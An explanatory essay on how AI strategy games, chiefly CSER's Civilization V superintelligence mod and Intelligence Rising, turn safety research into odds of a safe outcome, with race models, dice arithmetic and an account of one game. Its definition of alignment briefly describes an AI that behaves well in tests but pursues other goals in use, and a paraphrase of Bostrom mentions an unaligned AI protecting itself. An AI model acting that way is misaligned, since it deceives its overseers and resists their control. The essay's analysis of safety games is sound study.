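# How AI Strategy Games Represent Alignment Difficulty and the Payoff of Safety Research

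## What a game has to decide about safety research

Strategy games about advanced AI put players in charge of the companies or governments that build it. Over several turns, players divide limited resources between making their AI systems more capable and making them safe, while their rivals face the same choice.

Suppose a developer player (a person or team playing a company that builds advanced AI) has ten researchers. If she puts all ten on capability, she may reach the most powerful system first. If she moves four of them to safety, she will probably get there later, and in return she might get a guarantee that the system is safe, a better chance that it is, or nothing. In a real company, nobody could tell her with confidence which it would be. A game needs an answer because its rules have to determine what happens when she deploys her system.

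Much of the vocabulary for such games comes from military wargaming. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as one in which people make decisions, face friction, and have to respond to the consequences. It lists scarce resources and incomplete information among the sources of friction, and both make safety spending a hard choice.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion game in which participants play decision-makers in a scenario. A facilitator narrates events and rules on what the players' actions achieve. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game in which each organisation has a limited stock of AI "talent" to allocate every turn. Players roll one die for each unit of talent they commit to a project. They advance along a technology tree, a chart in which earlier technologies unlock later ones. In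 a debrief after play, the facilitator can reveal hidden facts and the players can question rulings.

In wargaming, adjudication means deciding the results of players' actions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes four ways of doing it, and each would treat the ten researchers differently. Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. A rule might be, for example, that four researchers working for three turns make the system safe. Under free adjudication, the people running the game decide using their own judgment and experience. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the fixed rule but lets the adjudicator modify or overrule the outcome. Under consensual adjudication, players and adjudicators decide the result together. Dice or a computer's random numbers can add chance.

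Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A company can build a very capable system and still fail at this, for instance by training one that behaves well in tests but pursues other goals in use. Alignment difficulty is the amount and kind of work needed to align a system of a given capability. Experts disagree widely about it, so a game designer has no agreed figure to use in the rules.

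### The payoff rule

The payoff rule is the part of a game that turns safety effort into a safe or unsafe outcome, or into the probability of each. It is written as a function, p(x, c, d).

- p is the chance of a safe outcome, from 0 (certain failure) to 1 (certain success).
- x is the safety effort the developer has put in, in whatever unit the game counts: researchers, research points, money, turns.
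- c is the capability of the AI system.
- d is alignment difficulty.

More effort (x) normally raises p or leaves it unchanged, and greater capability (c) or difficulty (d) normally lowers it. The player has some control over x and c but usually none over d, which is part of the world the designer created.

Many games use a single safety check, a dice roll or ruling made when a player deploys an advanced AI, to decide whether it is safe. This leaves out risk that can accumulate over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that increase capability while a safety threshold rises at its own pace. The risk of disaster is zero while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a rate λ that depends on the size of the gap, and a pause does not remove the risk until safety has caught up. If the gap stayed constant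 for a time t, the chance of avoiding disaster would be p = e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.1 a year, that is about 90 per cent after one year and 37 per cent after ten.

When a developer player's safety spending is rewarded or wasted, the result reflects the designer's assumption. This matters because people run these games so that players will draw lessons from them. *Intelligence Rising*, an AI strategy game whose audience includes decision-makers, exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The UK Ministry of Defence warns that games which understate or overstate the consequences of an event can teach false lessons, and it makes the designer responsible for reducing that risk.

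Military designers can sometimes check their rules against trials. Between the world wars, the US Navy ran live tests of how accurate air attacks were and used the results to improve the wargame rules at its Naval War College. Nobody can run an equivalent trial on an AI system that does not exist yet, so the designer of an AI game has to choose p largely by judgment.

In choosing the rules for safety research, a designer answers five questions, including any they never considered. For example, a designer who doesn't think about whether safety work slows a company down, and so leaves it out of the rules, makes a game in which safety work causes no delay.

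### What shape does the return take?

Under a threshold rule, the outcome changes only when a total reaches a set number. If a system needs six safety researchers, having only five achieves nothing, and adding a seventh makes no difference. If T(c, d) is the amount needed, then p is 1 when x is at least T, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold for sufficient safety research can rise as AI systems become more capable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the level it has reached. Deployment is safe only if the range lies above the frontier. Safety research extends the range and capability research advances the frontier, so safety work that was enough for last year's system may not be enough for this year's.

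With a steady return, each unit of effort is worth the same as the one before. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that wins the race with safety level s avoids catastrophe with probability s. The paper sets s at 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for one that observes a moratorium, so a racing winner runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

With diminishing returns, the first few researchers remove most of the danger and later ones work on what is left. A simple version is p = 1 − e^(−kx), where p is the chance that a system is aligned, x is the amount of safety research, and k is smaller for more capable systems or harder worlds. In Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the chance of an aligned system approaches certainty as research time grows. Any such curve must eventually flatten, since p cannot rise above 1.

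The return on safety research can also be zero. A designer might set it to zero because they believe alignment is so easy that systems will be safe anyway, or so hard that no available research helps. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a third reason, which is that the safety threshold advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. Neither firm can speed it up by spending more, but either can slow down and let safety catch up.

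### Does the player see the odds?

The rulebook might include a table showing the developer player that four safety researchers give her a 60 per cent chance of success, or the facilitator might keep that number private. Good wargaming practice supports both choices. The UK Ministry of Defence wants outcomes, and the reasons for them, to be open to scrutiny. It also regards uncertainty as a basic feature of war that games should consider including, and it describes how the Royal Navy's wargamers in the Second World War made players acting as escort commanders view the game through a restrictive screen, with the U-boats' tracks hidden from them. A facilitator can meet both aims by concealing the facts during play and explaining them in the debrief.

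A player may not know p. Even if she knows that p was 0.6, she may not know whether her own system came out safe, because its real goals are a hidden property, which is a fact about the AI that exists in the game but that the developer player cannot see.

Showing players the odds also means they don't have to estimate the risk themselves. In Carlsmith's model, developers need "risk evaluation" to track where the safety range and the capability frontier lie, and *Against racing to AGI* counts this as a large part of safety research. A real developer would have to pay researchers to estimate the risk, and their estimate would probably have a wide margin of error.

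### Does safety work cost speed?

If safety and capability work draw on the same ten researchers, every researcher who moves to safety leaves capability. Tan calls this loss of capability work by its common name, the "alignment tax". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the same trade-off, with computing power in place of staff, as a familiar mechanism in models of AI competition. A designer could instead give each company a separate safety budget, which would remove the temptation to divert safety resources to capability.

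The tax can take both money and time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies racing to build AI either follow safety procedures or ignore them. Those that follow them pay a fee and move more slowly than those that don't. In a game, a rich company can absorb the fee, but it can't use money to make up the lost turns unless the rules let players buy speed.

Speed also affects safety. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a developer that races spends less time at each level of capability, and so has less time to do safety research on systems of that level. In a game that measures x in researcher-turns, a player who rushes therefore has fewer people working on safety, because some have moved to capability, and those who remain have fewer turns to work.

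### Is the benefit shared with rivals?

If one company's safety findings count towards every company's total, a player can leave the research to others and still benefit from it. Harm can be shared even when findings are not. If one company's unsafe system can ruin everybody, that company's caution also protects its rivals.

In *To regulate or not*, a company that skips precautions may suffer a setback and lose what it has earned, while its competitors carry on. The probability of a setback rises in proportion to how often the company skips precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a race model that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, in which a disaster instead leaves every firm with nothing. Only the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster, so a careful firm that comes second gets no protection from its own care. Cutting safety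 improves a firm's chance of winning, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

Formal models disagree about whether players hold back when a disaster is shared and large enough. Tan finds that when the same catastrophe appears in both players' payoffs, it cancels out of the decision whether to deploy or wait, so making it worse restrains neither player. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the disaster also hits both firms, yet a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Much of the difference probably comes from what the runner-up gets. In Tan's race, second place is worth roughly nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both go on earning until disaster strikes, and a firm that pauses can start again. Making the disaster shared therefore does not determine the best strategy by itself, because the strategy also depends on the prizes the designer chooses.

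### Does difficulty vary from one play to the next?

A designer can fix d permanently or have the facilitator draw a card at the start that makes the world easy or hard. If the threshold is fixed and visible, the second game is partly solved, because everyone remembers how many researchers were enough. If d varies and the players cannot see the card, they have to decide how much safety research to do in case the world is hard.

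Formal modellers similarly treat difficulty as an adjustable number. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* restates a race model in which one parameter represents how hard it is to build transformative AI relative to how hard it is to make it fully safe. A high value means that building the system is the main obstacle and making it safe is comparatively easy.

Changing the difficulty, d, changes p, whereas the dice only settle the outcome for a given p. Two plays with p at 0.6 can therefore end in opposite ways by luck. A group that spends heavily on safety and loses cannot tell from one play whether alignment was hard or the roll was unlucky, unless someone tells it afterwards. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions against drawing lessons from a single run and suggests several games, perhaps with different starting conditions or players. For alignment, the starting conditions that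 vary would have to include d, because ten plays at the same difficulty would average out luck without testing the designer's assumption about difficulty.

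## The Civilization V superintelligence mod, with research points and a visible risk counter

*Civilization V* is a commercial strategy game in which each player leads a civilisation from the ancient world to the near future, founding cities, fighting wars and researching technologies. In January 2018 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University group that studies threats to civilisation and human survival, released a mod (an add-on that changes the game). The mod adds superintelligent AI, meaning AI far cleverer than any human. A counter on the screen rises as players research AI, safety work slows the rise, and everybody loses if it reaches 800.

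Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, managed the project and the developer Shai Shapira made the mod, according to CSER's announcement. They released one version for the ordinary game and one for its *Brave New World* expansion. (Avin's later game, Intelligence Rising, has a separate origin in a role-play he joined in 2017, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page.)

In The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*, Avin said his colleagues made the mod to draw people with the right skills into AI safety and to test their own ideas. He elaborated on the testing in MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI’s existential threat*, saying the group wanted to put its concepts about superintelligence into a simplified but rich simulated world and see how players responded when they had to make decisions about AI themselves.

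### How the counter works

In the ordinary game, a player can win through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. In the mod, the player instead wins through science by reaching a target number of AI research points.

Players first research new technologies. Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* names two of them, "Machine Learning" and "Orthogonality Thesis". The second is named after the philosophical claim that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The new technologies let players construct new buildings, including research centres, which produce AI research points. A new "wonder", a special building that only one civilisation can complete, is based on the chess computer Deep Blue and boosts its owner's AI research. The first civilisation to reach the target number of research points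 wins the game outright.

Research centres also create the danger. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk’s Civ V mod* explains that every research centre on the map raises a single "AI risk" counter, whoever owns it. Militarised AI, another of the new technologies, gives a civilisation an advantage in war and adds significantly to the counter. Later in the game, players can slow the rise by building safety centres in their own cities or paying city states, which are small independent cities run by the computer, to build them. If the counter reaches 800, the players learn that somebody has created a rogue AI, and they all lose at once.

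A simple way to write this is

R(next turn) = R(this turn) + aN − bS

where R is the counter, N is the number of research centres on the map, S is the number of safety centres, and a and b are the points that each building adds or removes per turn. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer reports the limit of 800 but not the value of a or b, so the rates in what follows are illustrative.

If ten research centres on the map each add 1 point a turn to the risk counter, it fills in 80 turns. If safety centres halve that rate, it takes 160 turns to fill.

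That second figure assumes that the safety centres are there from the start, which the mod does not allow. If they begin halving the rate on turn 40, the counter is already at 400, and the remaining 400 points take another 80 turns, so everybody loses on turn 120. If they begin on turn 60, only 200 points remain, and everybody loses on turn 100. In this example, each turn of delay in safety work brings the loss one turn sooner.

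Suppose one civilisation owns all ten research centres, each centre produces 1 research point a turn, and victory takes 1,000 points. The civilisation needs 100 turns to win. Without safety work, it loses on turn 80 with 800 points. If safety centres halve the risk added each turn from turn 40 onward, it wins on turn 100, 20 turns before it would have lost.

Slowing down would not save this civilisation by itself. Five research centres would halve the speed of both the counter and the research, so the counter would still fill at 800 research points, but on turn 160. The civilisation survives only if it does enough of its research while safety centres are running, and slowing down helps only because it leaves more of the research for that period.

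In the notation p(x, c, d), the mod applies a threshold rule to accumulated risk. The chance of a safe outcome, p, is 1 if somebody completes the superintelligence before the counter reaches 800, and 0 if nobody does. The finished system gets no separate safety check, so under the rules as Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer describes them, a civilisation that finishes with the counter at 799 wins just as completely as one that finishes at 100. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms could race for years and avoid disaster by luck, but in the mod no player can avoid it once the counter reaches 800.

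### What the rule assumes about alignment

The rule treats alignment difficulty as known, since the limit is shown on the screen and a player who watches the counter for a few turns can work out how long she has before it reaches that limit. Avin told The Verge that a player who takes the AI path must ensure that safe AI research exceeds rogue AI research. This advice suits the mod because both kinds of research move the same counter and the player can compare them. She doesn't need the risk evaluation that a real developer would have to pay for, because the counter shows her the risk.

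Difficulty is also fixed, so a second game tests how well a player manages her cities, but she learns nothing new about how hard alignment is.

Safety effort also adds up predictably, because a safety centre always slows the counter. Its staff never turn out to have been working on the wrong problem, and their methods never stop working as the AI becomes more capable. Each addition to safety work therefore gives players a little more time, but that time changes the outcome only if it lets somebody finish the AI research before the counter fills.

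The mod also pools risk across the whole map. Suppose a player owns two of the ten research centres in the example and gives them up. The counter now rises by 8 a turn instead of 10, and everyone gets 100 turns instead of 80. She loses her chance of an AI victory, while the other civilisations gain 20 turns to pursue theirs. Safety centres work the same way, since one civilisation pays for them and all benefit. Avin called investment in AI safety "in some sense altruistic" and said the designers had tried to reproduce that in the game.

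To get round the problem, players can pay city states to build safety centres or negotiate AI treaties with other civilisations, according to the talk abstract in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*.

While playing the game, Avin was also surprised to find that a civilisation stuck between two aggressive neighbours has great difficulty managing AI risk, because its resources go into fighting wars. This follows from the ordinary rules of *Civilization*, in which a city that is building soldiers can't build anything else at the same time. Nobody had to write a rule linking war and AI safety, which shows an advantage of attaching a payoff rule to a large existing game. The finding applies to the real world only to the extent that armies and safety research compete for the same resources there.

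Players can also research AI long before they can research how to make it safe. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer thought this was one of the mod's more accurate features, since AI safety advocates often make the same point. Until safety research becomes available, players can reduce the risk only by holding back from building AI or persuading others to hold back.

But the technology tree also contains a more optimistic assumption. Safety centres are on it, so a player who keeps researching is certain to get them, and they are certain to work. Players never have to consider that nobody might find a way to make AI safe in time, however much they spend.

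### The player who could afford to wait

Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer never really faced the dilemma when he played the mod. He was so far ahead of his neighbours in technology that militarised AI didn't tempt him, and he felt no pressure to build an unsafe number of research centres. He could wait until safety centres became available.

He attributed much of this to the game's difficulty setting. He was playing on "prince", which he has always found a little too easy, though the next level up is far too hard for him. (This setting controls how hard the game is to win and is separate from alignment difficulty.) He thought that in a closer game, the tradeoff between gaining an advantage and raising the risk of catastrophe would have been interesting.

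His experience shows how much of the tension in a game about an AI race comes from outside the payoff rule. Suppose safety centres are 50 turns away. If no rival has any research centres, waiting delays the player by 50 turns and adds nothing to the counter. If a rival is 30 turns from the research target, waiting means losing to the rival. The rule for the risk counter is the same in both cases. A designer who wants players to feel torn about safety spending has to make sure a rival is close behind them, and the mod left that to the existing game.

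*Civilization* is not very good at providing close rivals late in the game. The reviewer considered the late game by far its weakest part, because a player who has pulled ahead becomes very hard to stop. The mod's additions all come in this part of the game. PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod* reports that the mod's creators suggested starting in the modern era so that players could see its full effects from the beginning. A late start might also help with the reviewer's problem, since the player would have had less time to pull ahead.

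CSER gave the mod to a closed group of testers before its public release, and their reactions were also mixed. According to the abstract in Civic Tech Field Guide, those reactions are a sign of how hard it is to make abstract ideas about AI risk concrete.

### The objection to a visible limit

The reviewer's main complaint was that the mod shows players exactly when the AI will take over, which is when the risk counter reaches 800. He argued that much of the real danger comes from not knowing this. Nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for a safe superintelligence, and he considered that the strongest argument for starting safety work as early as possible. A visible limit removes that argument from the game. A player who sees the counter at 600, rising by 10 a turn, knows that she has 20 turns left and that the next 19 are safe. If her calculation is right, she can put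 off safety work and lose nothing.

The computer could instead secretly pick a limit between 400 and 1,200, with every number equally likely. The average limit would still be 800, but a player whose counter stood at 600 would already have run a one in four chance of disaster, and the next 10 points would carry a further chance of about 1.7 per cent. If she reached 1,000, the next 10 would carry a 5 per cent chance. Every turn after 400 would carry some risk, so she would have a reason to build safety centres as soon as she could.

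A game of *Civilization* is long, and the reviewer admitted that it wouldn't be much fun to invest that much time and have everything end at a moment nobody could have predicted. He didn't ask CSER to hide the limit, and said that changing the system might not be the best idea, but that the mod should have somehow acknowledged that it was inaccurate on this point.

His concession seems right for a game of this kind. Somebody playing *Civilization* alone at home has no facilitator to explain a sudden defeat, and would probably see it as bad luck or bad design. One compromise would be to tell players that the limit lies somewhere between, say, 600 and 1,000, so that they could still plan but couldn't rely on stopping at 799.

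Without a debrief, any explanation has to come from the game itself. The reviewer noticed a few quotations attached to the new technologies and thought they were nearly all the explanation the mod offered. He discovered only after finishing that it also has detailed entries in the Civilopedia, the in-game encyclopedia, and he feared that most people would miss them. He wanted an "AI adviser" to replace the game's science adviser and present the main arguments to players at the relevant moments.

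### Michael Cook's criticism

Michael Cook, an AI researcher who built the game-making program Angelina, thought the mod was misleading in a different way. He made his case in a blog post, "Scientific Victory", which a user of the discussion site MetaFilter quoted at length in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018). Cook objected that the rogue AI always takes over unless players prevent it, rather than merely having a chance of doing so. He took the message to be that AI is fundamentally unsafe and that any experimentation with it will lead to the destruction of civilisation.

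Cook would have minded less if a hobbyist had made the mod in their spare time. He argued that the names of CSER and Cambridge made it a publicity tool with academic endorsement, and that players might take its messages much more seriously as a result. He also assumed that CSER had modelled the game's world-saving safety centres on itself. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer quoted his remark that the mod felt less like public awareness work than "a branding activity for the lab". The reviewer agreed that CSER stood to gain from exaggerating the threat, at least until people stopped trusting it, but he did not think that the mod exaggerated.

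Cook is right about how the rule works. Once the counter reaches 800, rogue superintelligence is certain to destroy humanity. The mod's Steam store description, which PC Gamer quotes, says that this "can" happen if too much AI research goes uncontrolled, so a reader might think the outcome is a matter of probability.

A research centre adds points to a counter, but players who build safety centres in time can research AI and win with it. The mod's Steam description also says that AI brings benefits at first. The claim that any experimentation leads to destruction is therefore too strong. It is fairer to say the mod assumes that enough AI research without safety work is always fatal. The designers left out the possibility that alignment is easy and safety centres are unnecessary.

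According to the reviewer, whether that is reasonable depends largely on an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that an AI with almost any final goal would also pursue certain intermediate goals, such as protecting itself and becoming more intelligent, because these would help it achieve the final one. If he is right, a capable system that nobody has carefully aligned is dangerous whatever its task. The reviewer found this persuasive but acknowledged that it was far from a scientific consensus, and that even Bostrom was reluctant to say firmly that doom is the default outcome.

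Making the disaster a matter of chance, as Cook's criticism suggests, creates a practical difficulty. A commenter in the *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* thread, who broadly agreed with Cook about careless communication, asked how a designer could get round the fact that nobody will play a game 10,000 times to see a rare event. The commenter had never seen the AI rebellion in *Stellaris*, another strategy game, and guessed that its probability was about one in five. At those odds, a player who ignored the danger in five games would have about a one in three chance of never meeting it. If the probability were one in a hundred, about 95 per cent of such players would get through five games unharmed, and many would conclude that safety centres were a waste of money. A designer could show the probability on the screen, so that players didn't have to infer it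 from their own games, but would then have to defend the figure.

Avin told MIT Technology Review that he was aware the mod could spread fear of AI, but argued that it also shows players the tools for reducing the risk. That is a fair answer to the worry that the mod will leave players feeling helpless. It doesn't address Cook's point about certainty, because the tools in the mod are as predictable as the disaster.

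Cook and the reviewer both wanted more uncertainty in the rule, but in different places. The reviewer objected that players know when the disaster will come, which a hidden limit would fix. Cook's objection would remain, because unchecked research would still end in disaster every time. To satisfy him, the designers would have had to include some games in which no disaster happens, however high the counter climbs.

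## Intelligence Rising, with safety technologies and a final dice roll

In Intelligence Rising, teams can research safety technologies alongside more powerful AI. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a final dice roll decides whether it is safe. Safety work improves the odds, but a team that has done all of it can still cause a disaster in which everybody loses. In the *Civilization V* mod, by contrast, a player who completes the superintelligence in time is certain to win.

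A game usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, the teams are the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese company Tencent. A game has four to six rounds of about half an hour each, and according to CSER, each round represents two years.

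The game's most advanced AI, called radically transformative AI, is on the fourth and last level of the technology tree. It can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single agent that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together could do the work of a general one. A team wins if it develops either of them safely, but everyone loses if a team develops one with insufficient safety measures.

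### How the rules changed

Avin and his collaborators began with role-plays that had almost no fixed rules. The first structured version, the tabletop game they describe, came out of a five-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in September 2019. Each of its four teams had two roles: a chief executive and a head of the AI lab for a company, or a president and a defence chief for a government. A "world chaos" score tracked how much AI was harming global stability.

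In April 2020, the team began testing an online version played mainly through Google Slides and the chat service Discord. Unlike the tabletop version, it had formal conditions for winning and for collective loss. It also had a simpler technology tree with two lanes. One covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns from rewards in increasingly complex environments (reinforcement learning). The designers added "concerns", which are harmful side effects of AI that players can try to reduce.

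When in-person games resumed in 2022, players still used the online materials on laptops and phones. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the core rules of the online version did not change significantly between September 2020 and July 2024.

In 2023, the designers introduced a version with a "policy tree", based on research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. *Strategic Insights* excludes games with the policy tree from its analysis and does not describe any effect of the tree on the safety roll. The team also created separate rules for computing power after a participant asked for them. Until then, AI talent had represented researchers, data and computing power together.

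The game was still in use in March 2025, when Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) described people sitting around a table of cards and dice. By then company teams could represent firms such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game took four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that players of the online version tended to lose interest or start answering emails.

### What safety research costs a team

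Each round, every team chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public. An action can be almost anything, from passing a law to launching a cyberattack. To carry it out, the team draws on four resources: hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. Teams commit to their actions before they know what the others have chosen. With only two actions, a government dealing with an election and a military crisis may have none left for AI safety.

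Each team must also assign all its AI talent every round. The slides show three examples of what talent can produce. "General Language Model" is a research paper that gives its owner one more unit of talent. "Prompt Continuation" is a product that adds one point of budget, and "Automated Propaganda" is a capability that adds one point of soft power.

Safety technologies are on the same tree as other technologies and use the same talent, so safety work slows a company down. The setback can also grow over the game, because a unit of talent gained in the first of six rounds gives a company one extra die in each of the remaining five. A company that does safety work in the first round instead may give up those five extra dice.

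*Strategic Insights* reports that companies aiming for radically transformative AI often ask governments to fund or coordinate safety research, so that no company bears the cost alone. Teams can publish their safety findings for others to use or keep them secret.

A team that slows down for safety also risks losing the game. A rival wins if one of its four powers is 3 points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10, and *Strategic Insights* reports that it typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of AI's unaddressed side effects and hostile actions between the United States and China. At that pace, it would reach zero in another two or three turns. A company that wants more time for safety therefore needs the other teams to stop damaging stability.

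Players have few rounds for safety research partly because the designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. They wanted participants to consider that progress might be faster than expected, and covering a shorter period also kept the politics familiar. The designers were later surprised by how accurate the faster pace turned out to be.

### Dice for research

The facilitator resolves policy actions and research with six-sided dice, on which a 5 or 6 is a success. Research gets one die for each unit of talent.

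Each die has a one in three chance of success, so the chance that all n dice fail is (2/3)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (2/3)^n

The slides do not give the number of successes that a project needs, and this number matters a great deal.

| Dice rolled | At least one success | At least two successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
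| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |

If one success is enough to complete a technology, each added researcher helps less than the one before. The first raises the chance of completion by 33 percentage points and the sixth by 4. A team with several technologies to research would usually do better to spread its talent among them. If a team rolls six dice on one technology, it has a 91 per cent chance of completing that technology. If it rolls three dice on each of two technologies, it has the same chance of completing at least one, and a 50 per cent chance of completing both.

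If a project needs two successes, a token safety team of one achieves nothing, and the third and fourth dice add more than the second. A company would then have a reason to concentrate its talent.

### The roll for safety

A team that wants to deploy radically transformative AI must first complete the research, using the dice just described. If it succeeds, a second roll decides whether the system is safe. The safety research completed by then affects the odds of this roll. In most games, the facilitator also explicitly offers the team the choice to delay deployment.

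The designers have not published a table of odds. The slides refer only to "insufficient safety measures", and *Strategic Insights* describes the safety check without giving numbers. Facilitators also determine a system's safety in different ways, so there may be no single table for every game. At one stage, the team shared its introductory slides publicly but withheld the complete rules because many were still under development.

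A company therefore knows which safety technologies exist and which ones it has, but may not know how much each improves its chance of success on the final dice roll. A player can count her completed technologies and still be unsure whether that chance is 60 or 90 per cent, whereas in the mod she could work out from the risk counter how many turns she had left.

Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone. If each system independently has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) when two teams deploy and 51 per cent when three do. For three deployments to be as safe as one at 80 per cent, each system would need about a 93 per cent chance of being safe.

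This gives a careful company a reason to help its rivals with safety. If Alphabet raises its own chance from 80 to 90 per cent while two rivals stay at 80, the chance of a good ending rises from 51 to 58 per cent. If Alphabet instead shares research that raises all three to 90, the chance is 73 per cent.

The rule also gives a company that is behind a reason to deploy anyway. Suppose Alphabet is about to deploy and Tencent could do the same, each with an 80 per cent chance of a safe system. If Tencent holds back, the chance of a good ending is 80 per cent, but Alphabet wins alone. If Tencent deploys too, the chance falls to 64 per cent, but Tencent shares the victory.

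Suppose Tencent values its own victory, shared or not, at 1, a disaster at 0, and a victory for Alphabet alone at v. Holding back is then worth 0.8v and deploying is worth 0.64, so Tencent should deploy whenever v is below 0.8. In general, holding back makes sense only if v is at least as high as the chance that Tencent's own system is safe. A player who cares only about winning sets v at 0, and so should deploy even if her system has only a 10 per cent chance of being safe.

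Rolling separately also treats failures as unrelated, which is doubtful if every company faces the same alignment problem. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, every system is safe, and if it is hard, each system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. A single system still has an 80 per cent chance. But two systems are both safe 68 per cent of the time, and three are all safe 61 per cent of the time, compared with 64 and 51 per cent when failures are unrelated. If all the companies relied on the same flawed safety research, their failures would be even more closely linked.

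Rolling separately for each developer at fixed odds probably exaggerates the danger of having many developers if they use similar methods. Separate rolls would be more realistic if the main danger were each developer's own carelessness.

### The Singapore Agreement

One early online game included two attempts at radically transformative AI, and the two kinds of roll settled them differently. Gruetzemacher facilitated the game, with two people playing the United States and one each playing China, Tencent and Alphabet.

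The US players wanted to speed up safety research and stop research into more capable AI. After about six years of game time, their efforts led to the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. Under the agreement, the United States would police capability research at Alphabet, China would police it at Tencent, and safety findings would be public.

The early agreement had no arbiter and did not assure governments of oversight. It also left out companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony. The facilitator had these companies continue capability research, so the teams that signed could not gain unlimited time by stopping their own.

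Alphabet initially moved its research towards safety and spent soft power advertising itself as a responsible company, hoping to attract more talent. If such a campaign succeeds, the added talent can offset some of the resources spent on safety research.

Meanwhile, China was secretly building up cyber power. It had started with 5 points to the United States' 4, and could win if it led every other team by 3 for a full round. The US players were worried enough to let Alphabet research autonomous cyber weapons in breach of the agreement. Alphabet went further than the US players had intended and openly researched human-level decision making for AI agents, which unlocked AGI.

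The Alphabet player was relying on the safety research the teams had accumulated. Alphabet had the most talent and had done more safety research than any other team. It had also persuaded the United States to put all its talent into "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to give an AI the goals people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. The player reasoned that if somebody was going to build radically transformative AI, it had better be Alphabet. One of the US players recalled that Alphabet thought it had a reasonably good chance of passing the safety roll.

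Safety research had therefore made it more tempting to break the agreement. A company has little to gain from racing if it expects its system to fail, but one that has done most of the world's safety research can tell itself that winning the race is the responsible choice. The payoff rule supports this reasoning, since completed safety technologies make deployment more attractive as well as less dangerous.

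Alphabet had miscalculated and still needed one more research step to reach AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers, leaving Alphabet with one unit of talent, and so one die, for that last step. If one success was enough, Alphabet had a 33 per cent chance, but the roll failed.

Alphabet's safety research was never tested, because Alphabet failed the research roll and had no system to deploy. Assuming an 80 per cent chance of passing the safety roll, Alphabet had only about a 27 per cent chance of getting a safe AGI from that attempt, since it had to succeed at both rolls. But failing the research roll was harmless to the world. The only dangerous result was a working but unsafe AGI, which had a chance of about 7 per cent on these figures.

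The United States responded with nuclear weapons, but China's coalition kept its dispersed cyber forces and gained a decisive advantage. China then chose to develop CAIS and to spend years validating safety procedures before full deployment. A roll of a ten-sided die determined that the system was safe.

Gruetzemacher did not report what number China needed to roll, or how much the years of validation improved its odds. Each face of a ten-sided die has a 10% chance of coming up, so a facilitator can set the chance of safety in steps of 10 percentage points. In research rolls, by contrast, the odds depend on the number of dice.

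China had time for the validation because no rival was left to overtake it, much as Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer had time to wait for safety centres in the mod. Its decision was also unusual, since no team in the games covered by *Strategic Insights* delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns.

One of the US players was later disturbed by how easily they had accepted a gamble with the fate of the world. They had backed Alphabet's attempt partly because it seemed better than letting China win, but came to think that another team's victory would have been better than everybody losing. In the terms of the earlier example, they had set v too low. They wanted a version of the game in which all the teams could win together, since the rules had not rewarded their early efforts to cooperate.

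### Completing the list

Putting safety technologies on a tree turns alignment into a list of items that players can complete. A team can see which items are missing and assign researchers to them. In reality, researchers may not know what the remaining problems are, or may believe they have solved one when they haven't. Coherent extrapolated volition, for example, began as a philosophical proposal that nobody knew how to carry out, but in the game a team can complete it with enough talent and a good roll.

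The safety technologies are still less dependable than the safety centres in the mod. Research can fail on a bad roll, and *Strategic Insights* notes that military conflict can destroy safety research and give teams a reason to rush deployment. A team's safety effort, x, can therefore fall as well as rise.

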